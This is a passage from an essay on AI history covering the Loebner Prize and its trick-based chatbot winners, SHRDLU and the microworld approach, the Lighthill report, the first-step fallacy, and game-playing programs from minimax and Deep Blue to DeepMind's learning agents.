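Replies like these would have exposed the program in a chat about burgundy. But whimsical conversation is a style rather than a topic, so Weintraub's program could give irrelevant replies and still fit the description. After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed the program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, and then suggested asking the same question several times. Both methods broke the rule against trickery. Shieber thought Weintraub had found a loophole and deserved to win.

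Shieber named this strategy "PARRY's finesse", after a program by the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby, who also entered the relationships program in 1991. PARRY played a paranoid patient. It had more machinery than ELIZA, since it kept track of the conversation and simulated anger when provoked. In an experiment that Colby and his colleagues published in 1972, psychiatrists who read transcripts could not tell PARRY from real patients. But real patients with paranoia often ignore questions or change the subject, so the result does not show how much PARRY's machinery contributed. Weizenbaum responded with a parody model of infantile autism, an ordinary typewriter with no computer attached, which never answered. The joke is crude about autism, but it illustrates the flaw that bad answers cannot count against a program if its character excuses them.

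ELIZA's reception had alarmed Weizenbaum years earlier. According to Hutchens, he was disturbed partly by a spreading belief that the program had demonstrated a general solution to the problem of getting computers to understand language. People who believed this took ELIZA's method for a stepping stone. Shieber concluded that ELIZA had not been productive for research on language, though it had been in other areas.

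### Shieber's case against the prize

Shieber had been a referee at the contest. For the sake of argument he accepts that Turing's test is a good test of intelligence, and he asks whether a prize for it is a good idea.

Shieber begins by arguing that a prize needs a clear purpose and a target just beyond current technology. The Kremer Prize for human-powered flight met both conditions. Three postgraduate students began designing an aircraft to compete for it in early 1960, only months after Kremer offered the money, and flew it in 1961, according to the University of Southampton's *World's first human-powered flight*. Bryan Allen, a cyclist and hang-glider pilot, was the first to complete the full course, pedalling the *Gossamer Condor*. Shieber contrasts this with a prize that the newspaper *La Justice* offered for flying non-stop from Paris to Versailles and back under human power, which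 nobody ever won. At the time, the existing prize for human-powered flight required a flight of only one metre at a height of ten centimetres.

The Kremer Prize had another merit, which Shieber does not mention. Its rules required something that is very hard to do without flying. A man with springs on his shoes cannot travel half a mile in a figure of eight, however strong the springs are.

The full Turing test was much too hard in 1991, so the committee had to make it easier. Shieber's main criticism is that it limited the domain of the conversation instead of the task. A program can handle a specific task within finance, such as a typed request to withdraw money from a bank account, without being able to chat about finance. Free conversation about finance requires almost everything that free conversation about any topic does. Shieber compares the committee's rule to asking Charles Babbage,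 the nineteenth-century designer of mechanical computers, for a machine that multiplies only even numbers, which would have been no easier to build than one that multiplies all numbers.

The referees ran into this problem when they applied the rules. They agreed that a judge whose topic was Washington, D.C. could ask whether the city had any zoos, but not whether it was bigger than a breadbasket. A question about marmosets in Washington seemed odd. Asking about marmosets in the Washington zoo seemed fine, though one referee thought the topic of that question was marmosets. During the contest, a judge asked Clay why people called Mario Cuomo, then the governor of New York, "Hamlet on the Hudson". While the referees worried about whether this was allowed, Clay typed "His brooding" and went back to Shakespeare. She needed to know something about both the play and New York politics to answer,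 although the rules supposedly limited her to one subject.

The restrictions therefore helped programs that relied on tricks, because the judges could not question them closely. A program that conversed without tricks still needed nearly as much ability as before. Turing's argument depends on a judge who can ask anything, so success under these rules was no longer a sign of intelligence.

Shieber used the springs story to illustrate what he expected to happen next. Twenty-five years after the first da Vinci prize, the head of the committee announces that human-powered flight has hardly progressed, since everyone is still making springs. Epstein had similarly told the audience after the 1991 contest that there had been little progress in the twenty-five years since ELIZA. Shieber considered this a bad inference. A yearly contest shows only progress that improves the next year's entry. During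 the imaginary contests, the real Leonardo was studying anatomy and the flight of birds, which would not have helped anyone jump higher.

Shieber doubts that a better committee could have solved the problem by restricting the task instead, and he cites the Message Understanding Conferences as evidence. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded these yearly trials of language-processing programs. Their organisers spent years designing the tests, and the entrants were professionals. Yet over the last several conferences the entrants had moved towards less sophisticated methods, such as keyword spotting and template matching, because these scored well on the restricted task. Shieber concludes that behavioural tests of intelligence are "either too hard for a prize or too rewarding of incidentals."

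This is the most general claim in the article and has the least evidence. Shieber reports a trend in one series of conferences and gives no figures. A simple method that beats a sophisticated one may be a shortcut, or the sophisticated one may have been no good. To find out which, someone would have to try the simple method on harder material, and Shieber does not say whether anyone did.

Shieber proposed that Loebner reward discoveries instead, as the Nobel prizes do. A committee from many fields would reward any original result that seemed likely to contribute to Turing's goal, even if it gave no advantage in a present-day Turing test, and would give no award until it found a result good enough. He pointed to the Leibniz award, which offered $100,000 for the first major new theorem whose proof a computer helped to find in an essential way. Mathematicians would decide whether a theorem qualified,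 and in the meantime the award's committee gave smaller prizes for promising research.

An award of this kind avoids shortcuts because it has no scoring rule to exploit. However, the committee has to recognise an early result that will prove important later, as the airfoil did for flight. Shieber wanted members from many fields so that they would not simply follow the fashion in AI, but he declined to name any result that deserved the prize. People had paper darts for a century without thinking of aircraft, which is a reason to doubt that such a committee would choose well.

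### Feynman's two prizes

Even a well-timed prize can be won without the new method its founder hoped for if its rules specify only a result. In a letter to *Salon*, Mike Martucci compared the Loebner Prize with a prize that the physicist Richard Feynman announced in a 1959 talk, for an electric motor that would fit in a cube 1/64 of an inch on a side. Martucci wrote that Feynman had wanted to encourage new miniaturisation technology, but that the winner used conventional techniques.

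Caltech's magazine, Engineering and Science (1960), reported that the winner, an engineer named William McLellan, built the motor over two and a half months of lunch hours, using a microscope, a watchmaker's lathe and a toothpick. The working motor had 13 parts and weighed 250 micrograms.

The idea that Feynman felt cheated has less support. In his announcement, quoted in full in Pease's *Feynman's incentive prizes* (2011), he asked only for a working motor of the right size that could be controlled from outside, and he predicted that claimants would soon come forward. TIME's *The Feynman Awards* described him as professing to be delighted. The parallel with the Loebner Prize still holds for the rules, because the size limit didn't require a new way of making small things, so McLellan met it without finding one.

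In the same talk Feynman offered another $1,000 to anyone who could shrink a page of a book to 1/25,000 of its length and width and still read it with an electron microscope. He did not have to pay until 1985, when Tom Newman, a Stanford graduate student, used an electron beam to write the first page of *A Tale of Two Cities* in a square about six thousandths of a millimetre across (*Tiny Tale Gets Grand*, Engineering & Science, 1986). This target did require a new method, but the prize did not lead to it. Newman was already working on electron beams for making computer chips, with US Army funding, and needed a pattern to demonstrate his equipment.

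Feynman's page fits Shieber's view that the decisive work often happens outside the contest. It also suggests a drawback of Loebner's insistence on naming a winner every year. Feynman set a fixed standard and paid nobody until someone met it. If he had paid $1,000 each December for the smallest page so far, people using very fine engraving needles would probably have won for years.

### Loebner's replies and the later contests

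Loebner answered Shieber in the same issue of the journal that carried the criticism. He rejected the charge that the prize had no clear purpose, writing that his main aim was to develop the Turing test itself, which scientists and philosophers had discussed for decades without running it. He has a good case, since nobody had worked out how to handle the marmosets or score eight conversations at once until the contest made it necessary. Loebner also pointed out that Shieber himself had promised lessons from the contest in his title.

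Loebner had also replied to the springs story that a yearly prize leaves time for long-term work. Contestants had to beat one another, not a perfect program, so someone with a five-year plan could skip four contests and be sure of a fifth. Weintraub did spend five years on his program, and Robby Garner, who won twice, had been writing similar programs for fifteen years when he competed in 1995. But Hutchens judged the entries no more capable than the programs of thirty years earlier.

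Jason Hutchens then gave himself February 1996 to build a program from scratch, because he wanted to demonstrate that the contest was futile. He read the transcripts of all the earlier contests and noticed that programs gave themselves away mainly by repeating themselves word for word, and that long replies seemed more human than short ones. He therefore made his program's replies long and prevented it from repeating itself. He also wrote answers for common small talk, witty responses to the judges' usual traps, such as sums and nonsense words, and hundreds of templates for turning a judge's words around. The University of St Andrews' *The problem with the Loebner Prize* records that he won.

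Hutchens's win supports Shieber's view that the contest rewarded tricks, but it counts against his explanation, which blamed the lack of time between contests. Loebner was right that a yearly prize permits long-term work. Several people had plenty of time, but they used it to build better tricks because the judges' rankings gave them no credit for anything else.

When Hutchens's program ran out of prepared answers, it could build a sentence by choosing each word according to how often that word had followed the previous two in a stored collection of text. Hutchens entered a separate program that did only this, as a joke, and expected it to come last. The method is a crude precursor of the language models behind today's chatbots. The mathematician Claude Shannon had generated text this way in the 1940s, so the contest deserves no credit for it. When the method appeared in the 1996 contest,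 neither the judges nor Hutchens had any reason to think it more promising than the jokes about sums.

In the 1995 contest, the organisers dropped the topic limits and allowed trick questions and gibberish, and all the judges worked in or around the computer industry. The programs did considerably worse than before. Thomas Whalen, who had won the previous year with a program that answered questions on a fixed subject, tried to keep the conversation narrow by having his program play a barely literate night cleaner in trouble over a stolen radio. It did well while the judge asked about the cleaner's job, but when it swore at the judge and the judge objected, it could only answer "Huh?" and "Beats me."

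Weintraub won for the fourth time in five contests. Whalen thought he had lost because he refused to use irrelevant replies, which judges tolerated better than an admission of ignorance. Evasive programs could therefore still beat more serious ones, even though free questioning stopped them all from passing as people. Loebner's rules required a winner even when every program failed, so the ranking depended on how the programs failed. Loebner later added a $25,000 prize for a program that could fool half the judges by text. Weintraub's program had done so in 1991 under the restricted rules, but the International Herald Tribune (2001) reported that nobody had yet won the new prize.

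Loebner predicted that primitive winners would attract rivals, and the number of entrants did eventually grow. It fell from six programs in 1991 to three in 1992, but Salon's *Artificial stupidity* reports that more than 40 entered in 2002. One entrant, Richard Wallace, had already won twice with a program called ALICE, and he said in Salon's *Artificial stupidity, Part 2* that the yearly prize had certainly motivated him. However, most of the newcomers were hobbyists or small companies, and the big AI laboratories stayed away.

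The newcomers mostly refined the old approach. ALICE chose from a very long list of canned replies and remembered nothing from one exchange to the next. Wallace released the software for writing such lists, and others built on it. Steve Worswick's Mitsuku, which used the same technology, won in 2013 (*Congratulations to Steve Worswick*, 2013). By 2019 it had won five times, including four in a row (Swansea University, *Mitsuku wins 2019 Loebner Prize and Best Overall Chatbot at AISB X*, 2019). Weaker entrants still used all-purpose replies. In the 2018 selection round, the organisers asked a program called Aidan whether it consented to their recording the conversation. It replied "really, tell me more" and scored zero (Martin, *AISB Loebner Prize 2018 Finalist Selection Transcripts*, 2018).

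Loebner had also defended research on springs for its by-products, which he thought might have included an earlier understanding of stress and strain. The contest had by-products too. Karl von Wendt, whose German company came fourth in 2002 with a program called Elbot, told Salon that competing had taught the company how to improve the program. He thought a bank could use such a character to answer customers' questions and help them fill in forms. He also called the contest much more entertainment than science.

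In 2003 Loebner wrote in *Letters* that the Turing test is only one measure of intelligence, but that a program that passes it will probably do well on other measures too. The contest's winners don't support this prediction, because they never came close to passing the full test and the tricks that earned their rankings were useless for anything else. The prediction looks better now that language models have passed short Turing tests and also score well on many tests unrelated to imitating people. Both outcomes fit the view that a high score in conversation is informative only if one knows how the program achieved it.

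### Dennett's school figures

Dennett recalls chairing the prize committee for the second, third and fourth contests (Dennett and Epstein 2008, in *Parsing the Turing Test*). He wanted to attract the laboratories that were staying away. He thought passing the Turing test was not a sensible project for them because it took "too much Disney and not enough science."

Dennett and the computer scientist Danny Bobrow proposed a preliminary round modelled on the school figures in skating, in which skaters had to trace set patterns on the ice. Programs would first have to complete tasks such as working out what pronouns referred to or handling arguments with an unstated premise. Only those that did well would go on to chat with the judges. Loebner rejected the plan, and Dennett resigned.

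Years later, Dennett told Salon, "Don't expect aeronautical engineers to be interested in high-jump competitions." He also compared the contest to a race down a mountain that the first car over the cliff can win, and said that nobody would enter a Ferrari in it. John Sundman, who wrote the article, was unconvinced. He suspected that the leading researchers disliked the contest because it exposed how little they had delivered after decades of promises, and he pointed out that entrants risked only embarrassment if they lost. Sundman may be right about the embarrassment, but a serious laboratory had good reason to stay out of a contest that Hutchens could win with a month's work, whether or not it had anything to hide.

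The preliminary round would have eliminated most of the programs that won, because a program that swaps pronouns without tracking what they refer to cannot identify who "she" is in a story. But Shieber's dilemma applies to these exercises too, because contestants could have looked for tricks that worked only on pronoun questions, as later happened with a pronoun test called the Winograd schema. The plan also suited a yearly prize poorly, since there might have been many years when no program qualified for the final. Dennett asked Loebner to postpone the contest for a year or so if that was needed to make it respectable, but Loebner would not consider it.

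### Eugene Goostman

In June 2014 the University of Reading ran a separate contest, in which 10 of 30 judges took a chatbot called Eugene Goostman for a human. Kevin Warwick, the professor who organised it, announced that a program had passed Turing's test for the first time. The result reached the 30 percent that Turing had forecast for 2000, but two-thirds of the judges identified the program correctly. Weintraub's program had fooled a larger share in 1991, although under easier rules.

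The judges had five minutes to chat with a program and a person at the same time. One judge estimated that this allowed four or five exchanges with each. Eugene's makers repeated PARRY's tactic by presenting the program as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, which excused both ignorance and clumsy English.

In *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News*, Scott Aaronson reports trying an online version of the program, which may not have been the one in the contest. He first asked whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger. Eugene said it could not make a choice right now and asked Aaronson where he was from. When he asked how many legs a camel has, it replied, "Something between 2 and 4. Maybe, three?" It gave exactly the same answer for an ant. Aaronson remarked that he had known how many legs a camel has when he was 13.

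One of Aaronson's readers objected that the share of judges who took Eugene for a person means little without knowing how often they took real people for programs. This is a sound point about the contest, as Cynthia Clay's experience in 1991 shows, but it does not defend Eugene's answer about the camel. Other readers complained that a question about Mount Everest is not normal conversation, but Turing never asked for normal conversation, and Eugene's first evasive answer would have alerted any judge who was free to follow it up.

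Aaronson also rejected the idea that such programs measured the state of AI. He compared judging AI by them to judging fifty years of mathematics by how fast people can multiply four-digit numbers in their heads. He suggested looking instead at Google Translate, speech recognition or IBM's Watson, none of which came out of a chatbot contest.

Vladimir Veselov, one of Eugene's creators, did not share Warwick's enthusiasm. He called the result "No scientific breakthrough, but lots of media noise" and said the contest's conditions had made the job simpler.

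## Blocks worlds and the first-step fallacy

ELIZA and its successors could reply to a sentence on any subject because they had no representation of what any sentence meant. Around 1970, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) took the opposite approach and wrote programs that handled very few subjects but had a detailed model of each. The best-known subject was a table with toy blocks on it. A setting simple enough for a program to have all the relevant facts is called a *microworld*.

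### The case for microworlds

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert (1970) explained the strategy in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, addressed to the US Defense Department's research agency, which funded their laboratory. They compared it with how an engineer or physicist analyses a mechanical system. The engineer starts by pretending that the parts are perfectly rigid and that there is no friction. The equations then give the absurd answer that nothing could disturb the system at one particular frequency. Although this is false, the engineer takes it as a sign that the real system has a resonance near that frequency, and builds a second model that puts some friction back and covers only that range. The second model gives a sensible answer of two finite resonances close together.

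Minsky and Papert called each such model a "micro-world" and said it describes a "fairyland" in which almost every statement would be false in the real world. They wanted to build a collection of these models and find out how a program could use their predictions without taking them literally.

Minsky and Papert did not think that success on toy problems was enough. AI programs already did well by human standards on puzzles and games, they wrote, but hardly approached a small child's competence when a problem involved space, time or what people want. Their example was the fable in which a fox praises a crow's voice so that the crow will sing and drop its meat. A child can say whether the fox really thought the voice was lovely. Retelling the story in baby English would not help a program to answer, because it lacks knowledge of flattery, which requires knowing that people say things for reasons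 other than telling the truth. They guessed that a powerful intelligence could find its way in the real world with fewer than a million statements of this kind, which would take many man-years to assemble.

The blocks world was therefore meant to be one of many small worlds. The laboratory's *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report* said that blocks and children's stories were better suited to studying common sense than the puzzles, games and theorems of earlier research.

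### One command to SHRDLU

The most famous blocks-world program was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote as a student at MIT and described in his thesis, *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (1971). A person typed English sentences, and the program replied and moved a simulated arm on a screen. In *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (1973), Winograd wrote that nobody could separate the use of language from knowledge of the world, but that it would be folly to try to give a program everything a person knows. So he picked "a tiny bit of the world" and gave the program deep knowledge of that.

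The scene in his sample conversation had five blocks, three pyramids and a box. At one point the person typed, "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box." English grammar allows two readings. The person might want the blue pyramid that is on the block put in the box, or the blue pyramid put on the block that is in the box.

SHRDLU's parser, which worked out grammatical structure, first tried "the blue pyramid on the block" as the description of a single object. It checked this reading before parsing the rest of the sentence. The word "the" implies a particular object, so the program searched its stored facts for a match. These were short entries such as (SUPPORT B1 B2), which records that object B2 is on top of object B1. No blue pyramid was on a block, so the program dropped that reading and tried "the blue pyramid" alone, which matched one object. It could then take "on the block in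 the box" as the destination.

The program next turned the sentence into goals. The hand had to hold the pyramid before moving it, and a procedure called GRASP handled this step. GRASP checked that the object was movable and that the hand was not already holding it. If the hand held something else, GRASP called GET-RID-OF, which found an empty place on the table and put the unwanted object there. CLEARTOP removed anything on top of the object the program needed, checking again until the top was clear. Other procedures found a space at the destination, worked out where the hand had to go and moved it. The program then printed "OK".

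SHRDLU kept a record of which goal had led to which, so it could answer questions about its reasons. When the person asked why it had picked up a green pyramid, it replied "to get rid of it". The person kept asking why, and each reply went up one level in the record, from clearing a red cube to moving the cube to building a stack, until the program printed "BECAUSE YOU ASKED ME TO". The person also defined a "steeple" as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, and the program built one when told to.

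SHRDLU showed transfer on a very small scale. It could build something new by combining a definition it had just received with procedures Winograd had written for other purposes.

### Why the method did not grow

SHRDLU turned the phrase "a red cube which supports a pyramid" into a short search. It picked a block, checked that it was red and a cube, then picked a pyramid and checked whether the block supported it. If a check failed, the program went back to its last choice and tried another. With five blocks and three pyramids, there are at most 15 pairs to try. With a thousand times as many of each, there are 15 million, and every further object in the description multiplies the number again. Organizing the data well avoids much of this work, and a modern computer would get through 15 million pairs quickly, so the number of objects was probably not the biggest problem.

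A more serious limitation was that SHRDLU depended on having complete information. When the person claimed that there had been five blocks to the left of the box, the program replied that there had been only four. It could contradict the person because its store listed the position of every object. Likewise, it had rejected "the blue pyramid on the block" by treating a missing entry as proof that no such object existed. A household robot could not reason this way about a cup, because the cup may be in an unopened cupboard.

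The program's simulated world also contained nothing beyond the table. Winograd imagined someone saying, "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke." Here "it" means the table if the speaker has just asked for the tool box, but the bottle if the speaker has just asked for the furniture polish. To work this out, a listener has to know that nobody mends a Coke bottle with tools, that a broken bottle spills, that a spill can damage a table's surface and that people usually mention an accident to explain a request. Winograd wrote that his program's rules covered "only the tiniest bit" of such knowledge.

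Adding the missing facts would not have been enough. SHRDLU stored only a few facts, all about things that people could mention. In a larger world, a program must pick out the few facts relevant to a sentence from a vast number, and almost any fact may turn out to be relevant. The comparison with physics fails here because an engineer who has ignored friction knows what is missing and can add a term for it while keeping much of the first model, whereas Winograd had no such term to add. His table was so small that the problem of relevance never arose, so success there could not show how to solve it.

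Winograd's system was also laborious to extend. He defined every word as a small program that could consult the conversation and the scene. This gave him great flexibility, but a programmer had to write a program for each new word and make it work with all the others.

The program's vocabulary made these limits easy to overlook. It printed "I UNDERSTAND" when it accepted a new fact, and its procedures had names like GRASP. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott, whom Mitchell quotes in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, criticised researchers for naming parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped to produce. He suggested that someone who has called a procedure UNDERSTAND should rename it G0034 and see whether anyone still believes it understands.

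Meaningness' *How should we evaluate progress in AI?* reports that by 1986 Winograd had come to believe he had fooled himself and the whole field. In the book *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, he argued that SHRDLU's understanding was only apparent, and that computers could not understand natural language even in principle, at least with the methods of the time. But a commenter in *SHRDLU, understanding, anthropomorphisation and hindsight bias*, an online discussion, thinks it was entirely reasonable to expect real intelligence after SHRDLU, given how much researchers had achieved in the previous ten years.

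### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more requests to fund AI, and it asked an outsider, James Lighthill, for advice. Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and several responses. Lighthill approved of practical automation and of computer models of the brain. He was scathing about the work between these two areas, which he called "building robots" and which included programs for toy worlds.

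His main technical argument was the *combinatorial explosion*, the very fast growth in the number of combinations that a program may have to consider as its problem gets larger. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist who replied to him, put it as a formula:

number of paths = nʳ

Here n is the number of choices at each step and r is the number of steps. With 10 possible actions at each step, there are a million six-step plans, and with 100 there are a trillion. A faster computer helps very little, because a computer 100 times as fast can look only one step further ahead when there are 100 actions to choose from.

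Lighthill noticed that SHRDLU was giving AI researchers new hope, and he added a postscript about it. He called the thesis exceptionally good and thought it would be valuable for the study of human language. But he pointed out that SHRDLU needed a large computer and very sophisticated programming to hold a slow conversation about a table top. He argued that the combinatorial explosion would work "violently" against any extension to a much wider subject.

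Sutherland answered that nobody had expected to succeed by blind search. Researchers used *heuristics*, rules of thumb that direct a program to the promising options and let it ignore the rest. Lighthill had already argued that the heuristics came from human programmers, so the intelligence was theirs. Sutherland thought this missed the point, because working out how to express and combine such knowledge was a scientific achievement in itself. He called Lighthill's doubt about large stores of knowledge almost an act of faith, since nobody could yet know how much good heuristics could achieve.

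John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who gave AI its name, made a similar complaint in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He said that researchers had known about the explosion from the beginning. In his view, a researcher should choose a limited domain because it tests a particular mechanism, as geneticists use fruit flies. He admitted that much work in AI instead had what he called the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone makes a computer do something new and reports it without studying how the program did it.

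Lighthill was right that SHRDLU's methods would not work for ordinary conversation. But his argument does not rule out other methods, because the formula counts the paths open to a program with no guidance, and the dispute was about how good the guidance could become. He also reported that most students of the subject thought it unrealistic to expect general, self-improving systems with large stores of knowledge before 2000, and none appeared by then. But he wrote that handwriting recognition seemed completely out of reach, and machines now do it routinely. In the meantime, British universities and their funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade.

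### The monkey and the moon

Critics object that treating SHRDLU as a start on general intelligence commits the *first-step fallacy*, the assumption that any improvement on a limited task is progress along a continuous path to the full goal. The term comes from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a critic of early machine translation, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus popularized it. Dreyfus complained that AI researchers imagined themselves "inching along a continuum" from their first programs to real intelligence, which let them count any improvement, however trivial, as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

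The monkey gets a few metres closer to the moon, and a taller tree would get it closer still, so measuring only height would show steady improvement. But climbing can't take the monkey beyond the top of the tree, and it teaches the monkey nothing about rockets. Hubert Dreyfus thought the obstacle AI researchers had not expected was common sense, the kind of knowledge needed to work out what broke when someone dropped the Coke. Mitchell agreed in 2021 that it was still an obstacle.

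In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, written around 2020, the roboticist Rodney Brooks makes the argument with aircraft instead of trees. He compares the AI research of the previous decades to balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning to the engine that made powered flight possible. He expects AI to change the world as much as airplanes did. But in his analogy human-level intelligence is on the moon, and a century of improvements to winged aircraft will not get anyone there. He argues that reaching it will take the equivalent of rockets, which work on different principles.

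This is a stronger challenge to the paper-plane analogy than the springs story, because Brooks accepts that AI has achieved real flight. A wing needs air, and there is none on the way to the moon, so a paper plane is a good first step towards an airliner but a poor one towards a moon landing. Whether something is a stepping stone therefore depends on the destination as well as the method.

Brooks acknowledged that he had started with his beliefs and found the analogy afterwards. He also wrote that two hundred years ago nobody could have given a convincing argument about whether chemical rockets could reach the moon. The answer depends heavily on the strength of gravity. On a planet twice as wide as the Earth and equally dense, gravity would be twice as strong, and today's rockets probably could not put people into orbit. Brooks used this example to show how little anyone knows about the difficulty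 of human-level AI. But if so little is known, it is hard to see how he could be sure that existing methods would fail. Physics rules out flying to the moon on wings, and he offered no comparable argument about deep learning.

One of Brooks's readers objected that there are many useful and interesting things between today's programs and a human mind, but not much between the Earth and the moon. The reader suggested chemistry as a better comparison. Chemists gradually learned to make the molecules of living things, starting with simple ones, although people had once thought these molecules needed a special vital force. If intelligence is like that, we should expect partial successes along the way. The reader conceded that these successes could also encourage people to build longer ladders to the moon.

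George's catapult is the wrong kind of machine from the start, whereas the monkey's mistake is about distance. George also objected to the common argument that we can ignore biology because airplanes do not flap their wings. He pointed out that people got the idea of flying without flapping from watching eagles soar.

### Telling a tree from a staircase

The first-step fallacy is to conclude from an improved score that a program is nearer to general intelligence, without some reason to think that the same approach will keep working. But it is equally a mistake to conclude that the approach must be a dead end. The monkey story is persuasive because everyone already knows that trees are short and the moon is far away, whereas nobody in 1971 knew how far AI's methods could go or how far away general intelligence was.

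Some signs can suggest whether a narrow success is a step toward general AI before the outcome is known. One is whether each advance takes more work than the last. SHRDLU did badly on this test, since programmers had to make each new word fit in with all the earlier ones. Another is whether a method still works when the task changes. George proposed that researchers should claim human-level performance only on benchmarks that require a program to learn from few examples, cope with material unlike its training data and handle new questions or tasks.

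It also matters which part of the job the designers left out. Meaningness gives the example of someone in the 1950s who sees an advertisement for an automatic dishwasher, with dirty plates in one shot and clean ones in the next. The viewer might picture a two-armed robot and expect it to make the beds soon, but the machine is a box that sprays hot water. A person still does the part that would be hardest for a robot, which is picking up greasy plates from an untidy pile. A dishwasher cleans glasses better than most people can, yet it was not a step towards a household robot. For SHRDLU, Winograd did the equivalent of loading the dishwasher when he described the scene in tidy symbols and left out everything else.

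None of these signs is conclusive. In August 1972 Sutherland looked at the work that followed Winograd's thesis and thought progress was speeding up. He had good reasons, including new programming languages that let a program take account of why an earlier attempt had failed.

Mitchell's own examples show how hard the judgement is. Her list of supposed first steps included GPT-3. OpenAI built GPT-3's successors largely by enlarging and extending the same method, training a big neural network to predict text. One of them got the A in Caplan's economics exam, and later ones write working software and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove. GPT-3's method therefore did lead to much more general programs, so GPT-3 now looks like a poor example of a step that led nowhere.

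Mitchell's criticism of the inference still holds, because GPT-3's fluent writing could not show by itself how far its method would go. She noted in 2021 that researchers were debating whether more layers and more training data could produce understanding, or whether something more fundamental was missing. Researchers have since settled much of the practical side of that debate in favour of the method, but they had to build later models to do so.

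## Chess, Atari and Go

Chess is hard for people, so a program can't play it well just because the task is easy. But chess shares a simplification with SHRDLU's table of blocks, since the rules fix every legal move and the program always knows where every piece is. Researchers have used such games as narrow tests since the 1950s, and they have disagreed for almost as long about how significant a win is.

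### The case for games, and the fruit fly

A game has clear rules and an exact result, and a computer can play thousands of trials overnight for very little money. Researchers can also measure programs against human champions. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, add that the games industry produces a huge supply of well-tuned problems as a side effect of selling games. They also point out that work on a game had already led to a general method. While building a program to play checkers, Arthur Samuel devised what was arguably the first algorithm for *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that lead to reward.

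Geneticists study fruit flies because the flies are cheap, breed in about two weeks and inherit traits in much the same way as other animals. In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the fruit fly of AI, and McCarthy used the comparison against Lighthill in the 1970s. By 1997 McCarthy was unhappy with computer chess. He wrote in *AI as Sport* that it had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent the years since 1910 breeding flies to race. They would have learned some science, but mainly they would have "very fast fruit flies". He wanted tournaments to severely limit computing power, so that programmers could win only with better ideas.

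McCarthy thought chess was a good subject for research, but he objected to using the score as the goal. His objection is close to Shieber's complaint about the Loebner Prize, since in both cases a contest rewarded work aimed at winning the next one.

### Minimax on a small tree

*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) divides the classic game program into a search function, which looks ahead through possible moves, and an evaluation function, which scores each position the search reaches by how good it is. Alan Turing described this design in the early 1950s, together with *minimax*, the rule for combining the scores.

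Suppose you have three possible moves, and your opponent has two replies to each. The evaluation function scores the six resulting positions from your point of view, so you want a high score and your opponent wants a low one.

| Your move | After reply 1 | After reply 2 | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 5 |

Each move is worth only the lower of its two numbers, because your opponent will choose the reply that is worse for you. So you choose C, which guarantees at least 5, even though B could lead to a 9. The calculation is max(min(4, 7), min(1, 9), min(6, 5)) = 5. In a deeper tree, the program repeats this step, taking the minimum on the opponent's turns and the maximum on its own.

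The program can skip some of this work. After calculating that A is worth 4, it starts on B and finds that the first reply leads to 1. B can't be worth more than 1, whatever the other reply leads to, so the program doesn't need to evaluate the position worth 9. This shortcut, known as *alpha-beta pruning*, never changes the final choice.

A chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead, two for each side, means evaluating 35⁴ positions, or about 1.5 million. If the program happens to try the best moves first, pruning cuts this to 2,449. In general, pruning with this ordering reduces the number from nʳ, the formula Sutherland used for the combinatorial explosion, to roughly 2 × n^(r/2). The program can then look about twice as far ahead with the same effort, but the number of positions still grows exponentially with depth.

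### How Deep Blue won

IBM's Deep Blue lost to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and beat him in May 1997 by 3½ points to 2½. It ran minimax with pruning on 480 chips that IBM had designed only to play chess, and it could examine about 200 million positions a second. It followed forcing sequences, such as a series of checks, much further than quiet ones. Its evaluation function had about 8,000 features, such as king safety, and its builders set most of the features' values by hand with advice from grandmasters. It also had a library of openings and a database of solved endgames.

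Little of this was useful for anything except chess. The chips could only generate and score chess moves, and the 8,000 features described chess positions. The search techniques also work in checkers and Othello, but they were decades old by then. IBM's engineers did gain experience in making hundreds of processors work on one problem, which was useful to a company that sold large computers. Schaul and colleagues recall that researchers used to argue that serious progress on chess would produce techniques for real-world problems, and say that it did not.

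Deep Blue's approach didn't carry over even to Go, the board game many researchers turned to after 1997. In Go, two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. A typical position has around 250 legal moves, and nobody could write a good evaluation function for it by hand. Minimax programs never got beyond amateur level. In 2006, Plaat recalls, researchers found a better method, *Monte Carlo tree search*, which samples promising lines of play instead of trying every move. This shocked people who had learned that skipping a move means missing the trap behind it.

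### Programs that learn

Deep Blue's builders put their knowledge of chess into the program. Later builders supplied less and less.

| Program | What its builders supplied | What it could play |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | Rules, hand-set evaluation, openings, endgames | Chess |
| Atari agent, 2015 | Screen image, score, list of controls | 49 video games, with a new network for each |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | Rules, records of human games | Go |
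| AlphaZero, 2017 | Rules | Chess, shogi or Go, with a new network for each |
| MuZero, 2019 | Legal moves in the current position, results | The same three and 57 video games, with a new network for each |

The company DeepMind built all but the first. Its Atari agent took the pixels of the screen as input and estimated, for each joystick action, how many points would follow. It corrected the estimate after every action, using this target:

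target = points just scored + 0.99 × best estimate for the next screen

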